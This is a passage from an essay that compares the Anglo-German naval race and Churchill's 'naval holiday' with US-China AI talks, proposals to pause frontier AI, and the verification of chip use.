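In one calculation, *Racing to Ruin* (2026) values a stream of profit π at π/(*r* + *λ*), where *r* is the discount rate and *λ* is a yearly hazard. Suppose a company expects profits of $10 billion a year, *r* is 5%, and *λ*, here the yearly chance of a disaster that ends the profits, is also 5%. The stream is worth $100 billion. If waiting to make its AI system safer would cut the hazard to 2%, the stream would be worth about $143 billion. The company should then wait unless the delay would cost it more than 30% of its profits, for example because a rival got to the customers first.

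*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) follows Richardson more closely, using two linked equations for attackers and defenders of the financial system. Each side's AI capability grows in response to the other's. The starting point determines whether the defenders contain the threat or a runaway race follows, and a boundary separates the two outcomes, much as a level of 50 separated disarmament from escalation in the example above. A small improvement in defence could therefore make a large difference near the boundary but very little far from it.

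Not all of these models imply that competitors must race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. As in Katzke and Futerman's example, this depends on how likely leaders think they are to lose control of superintelligence and on whether they expect their rivals to stop developing it as well.

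## Arms limits tied to political demands

Britain and Germany both complained about the cost of battleships, and between 1908 and 1912 they discussed building fewer. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war before it slowed construction, but Britain wanted the slowdown first. Diplomats use the term "linkage" for making one agreement depend on another. The United States and China now discuss AI at the same meetings as tariffs, chips and Taiwan, so those disputes could hold up an agreement on AI safety in the same way.

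### Hardinge and the Kaiser, 1908

In August 1908 King Edward VII visited his nephew, Kaiser Wilhelm II, at Friedrichshof, near Frankfurt. Sir Charles Hardinge, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, went with him and brought up Germany's naval building programme. He warned Wilhelm that Britain would have to order many more ships in response and that ill feeling would grow. By Wilhelm's account, Hardinge told him to stop or build more slowly, and he answered that Germany would rather fight, because its honour was at stake. Hardinge's report is milder, but in both versions Wilhelm refused to discuss the Navy Law with a foreign government.

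Hardinge had asked for a cut and offered in return only that Britain would not speed up its own shipbuilding. That was a weak offer in a year when Germany was ordering more ships than Britain.

### Bethmann Hollweg's offers, 1909 to 1911

Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg became German chancellor in July 1909 and offered Britain talks the next month. He could not repeal the Navy Law, but Germany might lay down fewer ships in the next few years and make up the shortfall later. In return he wanted a political agreement. By November German diplomats had proposed that neither country would attack the other, and that each would stay neutral if a third power attacked the other.

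Grey disliked both parts. Postponing ships would save Britain little if Germany eventually built them all. The neutrality promise went further than anything Britain had given France or Russia, which it had no obligation to help in a war. Grey feared that France and Russia would see the promise as a change of sides and make their own terms with Berlin, leaving Britain alone against the strongest army in Europe and the second-largest navy.

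By the summer of 1910 Britain had reduced its demands to a German promise not to enlarge the existing programme and the exchange of shipbuilding information that Grey had suggested in 1909. Bethmann asked what Germany would get in return. The two governments were still discussing the proposal in July 1911, when Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir in Morocco to press France for colonial concessions, and Britain backed France. The exchange of information never came into effect.

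### Haldane in Berlin, 1912

Two businessmen, the British banker Sir Ernest Cassel and the German shipowner Albert Ballin, restarted the talks. In January 1912 Cassel took a short British memorandum to Berlin. Under its terms, Germany would accept British superiority at sea and would not enlarge its naval programme, reducing it if possible. Britain would not obstruct German colonial expansion, and each country would promise not to join aggressive plans against the other. The German government accepted this as a basis for talks but insisted on counting a new navy bill as part of the existing programme.

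Wilhelm announced the bill on 7 February, the day before Haldane arrived. It added three battleships over six years, a third squadron in permanent service and about 15,000 men. Tirpitz agreed to spread the extra ships over a longer period but would not give them up. When the Admiralty studied the bill, it worried more about the extra crews than the extra ships, because Germany could now keep most of its fleet ready for war all year.

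Bethmann gave Haldane a draft treaty. Under the draft, if either country became involved in a war in which it could not be called the aggressor, the other would observe at least "benevolent neutrality", favouring that country without fighting for it. In March Grey offered to promise that Britain would not make an unprovoked attack on Germany or join with other countries for that purpose. Germany asked him to add that Britain would therefore stay neutral if a war were forced on Germany, and he refused. The German government published the navy bill on 22 March, and the Reichstag passed it in May.

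The two formulas could have had opposite effects. Suppose Russia attacked Austria-Hungary, Germany came to Austria's aid and France joined Russia. Grey's promise would have left Britain free to help France. Under Bethmann's treaty, Germany could have said that the war had been forced on it and held Britain to neutrality while defeating France.

### When linkage helps and when it blocks a deal

Linkage helps when each side gives up something it values less than what it receives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Germany loses 3 points by building more slowly and Britain gains 5. Britain loses nothing by promising not to attack, since it has no plan to do so, and Germany gains 1. If Britain helps with Germany's colonial claims, Britain loses 2 and Germany gains 5. If Britain promises neutrality, Germany gains 8 but Britain loses 12, mostly because France and Russia would stop trusting Britain.

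| What Germany gets for building more slowly | Germany's gain | Britain's gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | 5 | Germany refuses |
| A promise of no unprovoked attack | −2 | 5 | Germany refuses |
| The same promise and help with colonies | 3 | 3 | Both accept |
| A promise of neutrality | 5 | −7 | Britain refuses |

In the third case, linking the two issues makes a deal possible, because Germany would not slow its shipbuilding, or Britain give up colonial advantages, without something in return. In the last case, Germany gains 5 and Britain loses 7, so even Germany's whole gain would not cover Britain's loss. The reaction of France and Russia decides the outcome, although they take no part in the talks.

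### Why the talks failed

1914-1918-online concludes that the talks had no chance of success because each side refused any agreement that would put it at a disadvantage. This seems right about neutrality, since Germany wanted Britain to stay out of a continental war, while Britain wanted to remain free to stop Germany from defeating France.

The order of the concessions mattered less. Two governments that distrust each other can limit their risk by trading in instalments, for example by postponing one ship in return for one colonial concession. But Britain could not divide a promise of neutrality into instalments. Even a small step towards neutrality would have alarmed France at once, whereas Germany could have sped up its shipbuilding again the following year.

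The new navy bill explains the failure of the talks less well than its timing suggests. In 1910, when no new bill was before the Reichstag, Britain asked Germany only to keep to the existing navy law, and Bethmann still wanted more in return than Britain would give. The bill widened that gap and ended the talks sooner.

The effect of Tirpitz, who could veto any agreement, is harder to judge. Bethmann himself asked for neutrality from 1909 onwards, so removing Tirpitz would not have made Britain accept the German terms. It might have allowed a smaller bargain like the one in the third row of the table. If Tirpitz put the loss from slower building at 10 instead of 3, he would value that package at −4 for Germany and block it.

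Germany's demand for British neutrality was the main obstacle, and Tirpitz's opposition helps explain why the two sides did not settle for a more modest agreement. Later events suggest that smaller bargains were possible once ships were left out. According to 1914-1918-online, leaders learned to "bracket" the naval race. British and German diplomats initialled agreements on Portugal's African colonies in 1913 and on the Baghdad Railway in June 1914.

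### American and Chinese talks on AI since 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November. The American delegation complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

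At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi did agree that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and provided no way to check compliance.

In October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed to a trade war truce in Busan, South Korea. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute says each side pledged to avoid steps the other would see as a major escalation. The pledge applied especially to American controls on chips and Chinese controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

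AI safety returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on it. Lizzi Lee, another DigiChina contributor, attributes part of the momentum to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April. Chinese officials first treated the model's abilities as hype or as an excuse to restrict Chinese access, but later began to worry that American companies could keep such tools to themselves while Chinese networks remained exposed.

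In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The agreement grew out of trade diplomacy. Negotiators discussed AI during economic and trade consultations, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

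In a speech on 10 November about Washington's aims for the dialogue, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

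Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not launch major operations by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control and doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions. It is unclear what China has accepted until the two governments publish a common text.

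### Which demands have come up alongside AI

China brought up American technology restrictions in Geneva, and the Busan truce tied chip controls to rare earths. Washington has since allowed licensed sales of the H200 chip. Then, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it restricted Chinese companies' access to better chips in foreign data centres. The AI dialogue continued through both changes.

The H200 has given Washington little leverage as a concession, because Beijing has been slow to accept it. Lee describes an argument in China between officials who fear dependence on American technology and others who want the computing power quickly. Bessent said in November that Chinese orders had been scarce.

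Trade is the issue most closely tied to AI, at least in timing. In September, a White House fact sheet announced the AI dialogue along with lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese plans to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and may decide there whether to extend it. If they don't extend it, the next round of the AI dialogue could suffer even if nobody has a complaint about AI.

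Xi also raised Taiwan in Shenzhen, warning the United States to avoid major disruptions to relations. Trump has made the link more explicitly, calling arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" with China. A White House review was still holding up an arms package worth more than $14 billion in September, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). Neither government has publicly offered a concession on AI in return for one on Taiwan.

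### How close the parallel is

No source here compares these talks with Haldane's visit, and the comparison fits only in part. Haldane was negotiating over the size of a fleet, whereas Washington and Beijing are discussing incidents, testing and human control, and neither is asking the other to train fewer models. Their talks are more like Grey's proposed exchange of shipbuilding information, which would have required Britain and Germany to give up very little. The two countries still failed to carry it out while they argued over larger questions.

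Bethmann also tied arms limits to politics more firmly than China has. He offered slower building only in return for neutrality, while China has presented the AI talks as part of a better relationship without setting a specific condition. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the talks "integral" to that relationship. This looser link still gives Beijing a ready reason to suspend the dialogue if relations get worse.

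The resemblance would be much closer if the two governments tried to limit AI development itself. The United States, like Britain, would want to keep its lead, and China would want something in return for accepting second place. The two obvious things it could ask for are both awkward.

The United States could offer China chips in exchange for restraint, but the chips would give China the means to speed up if it later broke the agreement. Chips also differ from the colonial concessions in the table because much of China's gain in computing power would be a loss of relative strength for the United States.

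The other is Taiwan, whose position is similar to that of France and Russia in 1912. If Washington made a concession over Taiwan's security, it would lose Taiwan's trust, and probably that of Japan and South Korea too. It would also put American AI at risk, since TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS argues in the DigiChina forum that Trump cannot reduce American support for the island without endangering his own AI ambitions. Feifei Hung, also writing there, is less confident. She thinks the administration already treats Taiwan's security as negotiable, in talks that exclude Taiwan.

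### Could a safety agreement stand apart from the rivalry?

Bessent said that the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he called for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne. Former American officials make a more self-interested case for separate talks on AI safety, which they think would give Washington a useful look at China's advances and weaknesses, as Chow reports. Triolo wants crisis channels and joint work on defence, and suggests that Washington consider helping China protect critical infrastructure against models like Mythos.

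Some evidence supports this view. In July 2024 China broke off nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan, yet four months later Xi joined Biden in the statement on nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen meeting also went ahead days after the new chip rules. But neither step required much of either government. A promise to delay a powerful model, or to admit foreign inspectors to a data centre, would be a harder test of the view.

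Both outcomes occurred during the Cold War. In 1969 President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted progress on nuclear arms talks to depend on Soviet help with Vietnam and the Middle East. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks began anyway. In May 1972 the two countries signed their first limits on nuclear missiles, less than three weeks after Nixon had ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. But in January 1980 President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the next major agreement because Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan.

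An agreement can become much less likely to last if it depends on other disputes. Suppose an incident channel would have a 90% chance of surviving a year by itself. If it also lapsed whenever talks on trade, chips or Taiwan broke down, and each had a 20% chance of doing so, its chance of survival would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 46%. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because such talks tend to break down together. Linkage might also make both governments more careful in the other talks, for fear of losing the channel, but Beijing seems very unlikely to give way over Taiwan to keep it.

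Those who want a wider settlement can reply that a channel is useful only to the extent that governments are willing to answer it. In a crisis over Taiwan, each government might suspect that the other's report of an AI accident was a cover for an attack. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) welcomed the Beijing summit for bringing AI into a broader strategic dialogue. Ferguson also wants a broader improvement in relations, but he would start with arms control and build détente on it, without waiting for the political disputes to end. In June 2026, he saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

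Whether to tie an AI agreement to political demands probably depends on what the agreement would restrict. Reporting accidents, comparing safety tests and keeping humans in charge of weapons leave the balance of power roughly unchanged. The United States and China both gain from these measures without political concessions, so tying them to trade or Taiwan adds risk and little benefit. The US government already tries to keep the dialogue narrow. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

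Limits on compute or on the capabilities of new models would change or freeze the balance of power, and China would want something in return for staying behind. Even those limits might not need a full political settlement, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles while they were still rivals. But by 1972 each could destroy the other, and neither had to accept a clearly inferior position. In 1912 Britain was asking Germany to accept such a position, and a limit that preserved the present American lead would require China to accept one too.

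## Churchill's naval holiday and proposals for an AI pause

Winston Churchill became First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, in October 1911. While Germany was demanding British neutrality in return for fewer ships, he proposed a "naval holiday" with no political conditions, in which neither country would start building new capital ships for a year. He offered it three times before the war, and Germany never accepted. Writers who propose pausing AI usually look to nuclear treaties for precedents, but the naval holiday raised most of the questions they have to answer.

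### Three offers

Churchill first offered a naval holiday in the House of Commons on 18 March 1912, as Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* (1912) records. He expected Germany to begin three capital ships in 1913 and Britain to begin five in response. If Germany began none, Britain would begin none, and Germany would save £6 million to £7 million. He thought this needed no negotiation, because Britain normally started its ships only after Germany had started its own.

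In the same speech, Churchill threatened that Britain would build 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany under the existing German law, and two more for every ship Germany added to it.

Germany added ships that summer. On 26 March 1913 Churchill moved the proposed holiday to 1914, or to 1915 if 1914 was too soon, according to Hansard's *Mr. Churchill's Statement*. Britain was due to begin four ships in 1914 and Germany two. He now acknowledged that France, Russia, Austria-Hungary and Italy would probably have to join.

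Churchill gave the fullest version of his proposal in Manchester on 18 October 1913. Germany would start its two ships 12 months late, and Britain would delay its four by the same period. The Spectator (1913) reported that this would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years. *The "Naval Holiday"* (1913), a report in a New Zealand newspaper, quotes his plan for bringing in the other powers. If Austria-Hungary stopped building, Italy could stop too, and then France and Britain would have less to fear in the Mediterranean.

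None of the offers included inspections. A keel on a slip was hard to hide, and Britain could protect itself by starting second. But a shipyard could spend the year stockpiling guns and armour to start faster afterwards. British admirals had suspected Germany of this kind of stockpiling in 1909.

In May 1914 Churchill hoped to meet Tirpitz during a British squadron's visit to Kiel. In a minute to Asquith and Grey, his proposed topics included a naval holiday, limits on the size of ships and an end to secrecy in shipbuilding (Churchill, 1914). According to Maurer (2014), he also wanted formal procedures for mutual inspection. Grey preferred to let the naval attachés talk first, Asquith agreed, and Churchill did not go.

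### The German replies

Germany sent no official answer to the first offer, though the Kaiser told Churchill politely that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. After the second offer, Bethmann told the Reichstag that he was waiting for formal proposals. Privately, his government asked its ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, to tell Grey that it did not want the subject raised in public again.

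Tirpitz ruled out the naval holiday in February 1914, but accounts of his reply differ. According to The Spectator (1914), he told a Reichstag committee that a holiday year was not feasible, but that Germany would examine positive proposals with goodwill. Maurer writes that Tirpitz said Germany would reject even a formal proposal. In 1913, Tirpitz had complained privately that the Reichstag was becoming less hostile to the idea.

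Some Berlin newspapers thought the holiday was a trick to help British industry. According to *Holiday Proposal* (1913), they argued in March 1913 that it would let British yards catch up on delayed work while German yards, which were short of orders, had to close. Churchill had just told Parliament that British yards were extremely congested, which gave their argument some support. He replied in Manchester that ships already under construction would keep every country's yards busy for the year. That was less reassuring in Germany, where the Schichau yard had started a battleship early in 1908 to keep its workers.

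Tirpitz also told a British journalist that France and Russia together were spending far more than Germany on warships. If Britain and Germany alone stopped building, Germany would lose ground to the two countries it was most likely to fight on land.

Ships funded by other parts of the British Empire caused another dispute. The Federated Malay States had paid for one battleship, and Canada was discussing three. According to *The Naval Holiday?* (1913), the German professor Hans Delbrück said these ships made the offer fictitious. He thought Germany might have cut its new ships from three a year to two if Britain had first cut its own from five to three. In March 1913 Churchill said an arrangement could cover the whole empire. In Manchester, however, he excluded the Canadian ships, and any that Britain might need in the Mediterranean, from his count of four British ships. He left it unclear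 whether Britain could build the excluded ships during the holiday.

The *Kreuz-Zeitung*, the leading Conservative newspaper, objected that accepting the holiday would mean admitting that Germany was building its fleet against Britain, and that the programme was Germany's own business (*A Naval Holiday*, 1913). The programme was also set by law, so the government could not change it without the Reichstag's approval. In a report quoted in Langhorne's *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914* (1971), the British naval attaché in Berlin called a retreat "practically a constitutional impossibility". He warned that repeating the offer would only help Germans who wanted a larger fleet.

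A holiday would also have frozen Britain's lead. On Churchill's figures, that would have been better for Germany than continuing to build. Suppose Britain has 16 dreadnoughts and Germany ten, which was about the ratio in 1913. If Britain adds four and Germany two, the lead grows from six ships to eight, whereas a holiday keeps it at six.

But the *Kreuz-Zeitung* believed Churchill wanted a holiday because Britain could not keep pace. If Britain could add only one ship while Germany added two, the lead would fall to five, and Germany would do better to keep building. The fairness of the offer therefore depended on what would happen without it. The newspaper was wrong about British capacity, since Britain stayed well ahead until the war.

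### Was Churchill sincere?

Lord Esher, an influential adviser to the king, thought Churchill was "playing to the radical gallery". Many Liberals hated spending money on battleships, and a German refusal made it easier to ask them for more money. Churchill admitted as much in May 1914, when he told Asquith and Grey that he did not expect an agreement and mentioned his difficulties over naval spending. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, pointed out that British naval spending had risen by £10.8 million in five years and German spending by only £2.75 million, as reported in the Poverty Bay Herald's *Rival Fleets* (1914).

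However, the offers cost Churchill support. Bolton Eyres-Monsell, a Conservative, called his position undignified and wanted Britain to show its strength by borrowing for the navy if necessary (Hansard (1913)). Senior diplomats and King George V wanted Churchill to drop the idea. Lichnowsky, who had no reason to flatter him, reported to Berlin that Churchill was serious. Churchill also pressed the case in private, telling Grey in October 1913 that Britain had a profound interest in a halt.

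Churchill would probably have kept his side of the bargain, because the holiday would have saved Britain £12 million and preserved its naval lead. For the same reason, his sincerity could not have reassured Berlin much. In 1912 he had written that Britain would "break these fellows' hearts in peace or their necks in war", and the holiday was a cheaper way to discourage Germany in peacetime.

Germany could have tested Churchill's offer with little sacrifice by postponing its keels for a few months and watching whether Britain laid its own. It never did, and Churchill told Parliament in February 1914 that German construction had not slowed at all since his first offer (Hansard (1914)).

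### What a mutual pause has to settle

To pause construction, Britain and Germany would have had to agree on who was ahead, what counted as stopping, how to check compliance, who else must join, what to do with idle shipyards and how the pause would end. Churchill's offers addressed only some of these points.

A pause can safely last only until the nearest outsider catches up. If two countries stop and a third is 24 months behind, they can pause for at most 24 months, and less if they want to keep some of their lead. That is why Churchill had to bring in other powers, and why each new participant makes a longer pause possible.

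How a naval holiday ends matters because postponed ships can still be built. In 1912 Churchill spoke of cancelling five British ships, but in 1913 he offered only to postpone four. If Britain had then started those four alongside the next year's ships, it would have begun eight at once. In 1909 Grey had made the same objection to Bethmann's offer of postponement.

An AI pause could have a similar problem. If developers stopped training for a year while chip sales kept growing at their recent rate, they would resume with about 2.5 times as much computing power. They would have lost a year of research, but their first models after the pause could improve on earlier ones by more than usual. A pause that also covered chip production would avoid this but leave expensive factories idle.

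### The Washington Treaty

In November 1921, eight years after the Manchester speech, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, 15 of them still under construction. The following February the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that halted most capital-ship building for ten years. It allowed Britain to build two new battleships, and France and Italy to replace some old ones from 1927.

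| | Naval holiday, October 1913 | Washington Treaty, 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is ahead | Britain, by about 16 to 10 | Britain and the United States are equal, and Japan has 60% as much tonnage as either |
| What counts | New capital ships | New capital ships, total tonnage, and the size of each ship and its guns |
| How each side checks | It watches the other's shipyards | Governments report each new keel and its tonnage, without inspections |
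| Who else must join | The other great powers, none of which had agreed | Five countries sign, and the Treaty of Versailles already limits Germany |
| Idle capacity | Yards finish the ships they have begun | Yards build cruisers and convert some unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers |
| How it ends | Building resumes after 12 months | Building can resume after ten years, and a country can leave at the end of 1936 with two years' notice |

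Better terms explain only part of the difference. Germany had lost its fleet, and Britain's strongest competitors were now its wartime allies, the United States and Japan. The United States could have outbuilt everyone, but Congress did not want to pay for it. Britain, deeply in debt, accepted equality because it could not afford to race against a larger economy. In 1913, Britain had been rich enough to stay ahead, and Germany had still hoped to improve its position.

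Hughes also offered to give up ships that his country had already paid for, whereas Churchill had offered only to delay ships that Britain had not begun. The Washington powers settled political questions at the same time, and in this case linking them to naval limits helped. They replaced Britain's alliance with Japan and agreed not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made it safer for Japan to accept a smaller fleet.

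Navies kept competing in areas the treaty did not restrict. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built many at the maximum size. Some countries also understated the weight of their ships. In 1930 another treaty extended the halt, but in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the first treaty, and capital-ship building soon resumed. Even so, the signatories had avoided a battleship race for well over a decade.

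### Proposals to pause AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if companies did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory stopped.

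The letter gave no way to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, and OpenAI had not published how much compute it had used to train GPT-4. A naval holiday freezes the gap between rivals, but a ceiling at GPT-4's level would have let every other company catch up with OpenAI. Critics doubted the motives of some signatories, as Germans had doubted Churchill's. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

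The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence instead of a pause of fixed length. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Lord Hunt, a former British minister, supports the idea. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he says he wants Britain to lead negotiations, and notes that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined.

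The statement is clearer than the letter about when the restriction would end, but it does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree. A bigger weakness is that it prohibits superintelligence without limiting the steps towards it. Each company could say that its next model was not yet superintelligent, so the prohibition might take effect only when it was too late to be useful.

#### The draft agreement

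The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations a model takes:

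- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², they could train freely.

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum. Companies could keep running existing models, which would use chips that would otherwise sit idle.

The coalition would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. If each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one. Less precise arithmetic might halve those times. Someone could therefore easily break the monitoring rule with a small hidden group of chips, but could not use those chips to train a large model quickly.

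Better methods would weaken the limits on training compute. If researchers cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after three years a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would match one that takes 27 × 10²⁴ today. That is more than GPT-4 took, if R1 used a fifth as much as GPT-4. The draft therefore also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence. Research would be much harder to check than chips, because a few people can do it on a small scale and keep the results to themselves.

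Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, so nearly every country would have to take part.

Proponents admit that the agreement would give up America's technological lead, cost industry a great deal and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals accept such sacrifices when they face a common danger, as Britain and the Soviet Union did against Hitler. But by then Hitler had already invaded the Soviet Union. MIRI's scenario requires either Washington or Beijing to be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other to be worried enough to hesitate. Neither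 government has said anything close to this. Without that shared fear of losing control, the United States would see the agreement as a gift to China, and China might see it as an American attempt to inspect its data centres.

#### Anthropic's coordinated pause

In 2026 Anthropic, a company near the front of the race, proposed a coordinated pause in frontier AI development. It was concerned that AI systems might soon improve their successors with less and less human involvement, so that progress would outpace companies and governments. It accepted that a company that stopped alone would lose its place to others.

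Critics suspected Anthropic of trying to protect its lead, and Churchill faced the same suspicion. The danger can be real even if the leader would benefit from a pause, but that benefit is a reason to look closely at the terms. An offer would be more convincing if the leader gave up something it already had, as Hughes did. An AI company could let competitors' inspectors into its laboratories or keep its strongest models out of use. Amodei himself has not gone as far as the proposal, and his essays on pacing the frontier reject a pause.

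#### A cap on data-centre power

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post written before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each can build. It argues that AI systems can improve themselves rapidly only with a great deal of extra capacity. Other countries could join, and could build more than their present share to serve their own people.

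Power is convenient to limit because large data centres are visible from space and give off a lot of heat. The post would add a chip register and short-notice inspections, both modelled on the rules for nuclear material. It argues that companies would benefit too, since customers have not yet absorbed what current models can do. It accepts that stock markets would probably fall, but argues that an early correction would be better than a later, larger one.

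A limit on power does not limit compute equally on both sides. At Horinger, Huawei needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. If an American data centre with newer Nvidia chips needed 0.7 kilowatts, one new gigawatt would give the United States the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s and China about 480,000. China would have reason to demand a higher limit or better chips. The cap would also restrict compute less over time as chips became more efficient, and companies could replace old chips in existing buildings without adding power capacity. After 1922, naval designers similarly got more fighting power out of the same tonnage.

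The power cap would be the easiest of these plans to start, and the MIRI draft would be the most likely to stop progress if governments could enforce it. Limiting chips as well as power would close the largest gap in the power cap without the research bans that make the MIRI draft so hard to accept.

### Checking how chips are used

Churchill's naval holiday would have been easier to verify than a pause in AI development, because a shipyard could not hide a capital ship under construction. Inspectors at a data centre can see the chips but not what the chips are computing.

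Scher and colleagues would begin by finding the chips, using sales records, intelligence agencies, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. New advanced chips are relatively easy to track because nearly all of them come from a few factories. Older chips are harder to track, especially smuggled ones. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If inspectors missed 1% of them, those 6,600 could train a model with 10²⁴ operations in under five days, on the same assumptions as before.

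The next step is to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. Reasoning models have made this harder. Developers train them partly by having them answer huge numbers of questions and rewarding good answers, and generating those answers looks much like serving customers. A developer could also split a training run among several sites. The draft would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and later replace some inspectors with tamper-resistant devices built into the chips. Those devices still need development.

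Inspectors would also have to confirm what a chip is doing without learning the details of a company's models or a military's plans. Washington and Beijing would each worry that the other's inspectors were spies, and both would want assurance that the devices contained no backdoors. A limit on the number or power of chips avoids many of these problems, because inspectors can check it from outside or with a simple count. Such a limit is cruder, but governments could begin with it while engineers developed ways to verify how chips are used.

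### Legal and diplomatic obstacles in late 2026

American companies that agree to slow down may break competition law, even if their reason is safety. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

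Public statements are weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed plan, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives away from anything more specific. A good argument against a broad exemption is that companies allowed to agree to delay products could use the delay to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

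A law requiring every developer to stop would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be following a rule rather than bargaining with one another. It would also bind companies that did not want to stop. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers, so a pause in both countries would still require an agreement between their governments.

The closest thing to an international commitment in late 2026 is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google, Meta, the United States and China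 did not sign. A pause among the signatories alone would leave out both governments that could enforce one and two of the companies best able to take the lead while the others waited.

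## Rising and ruling powers: the Thucydides Trap

A pause would freeze the balance of power between rivals. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argues that war becomes likely when that balance shifts because a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. He calls this the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta.

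### Twelve wars in 16 cases

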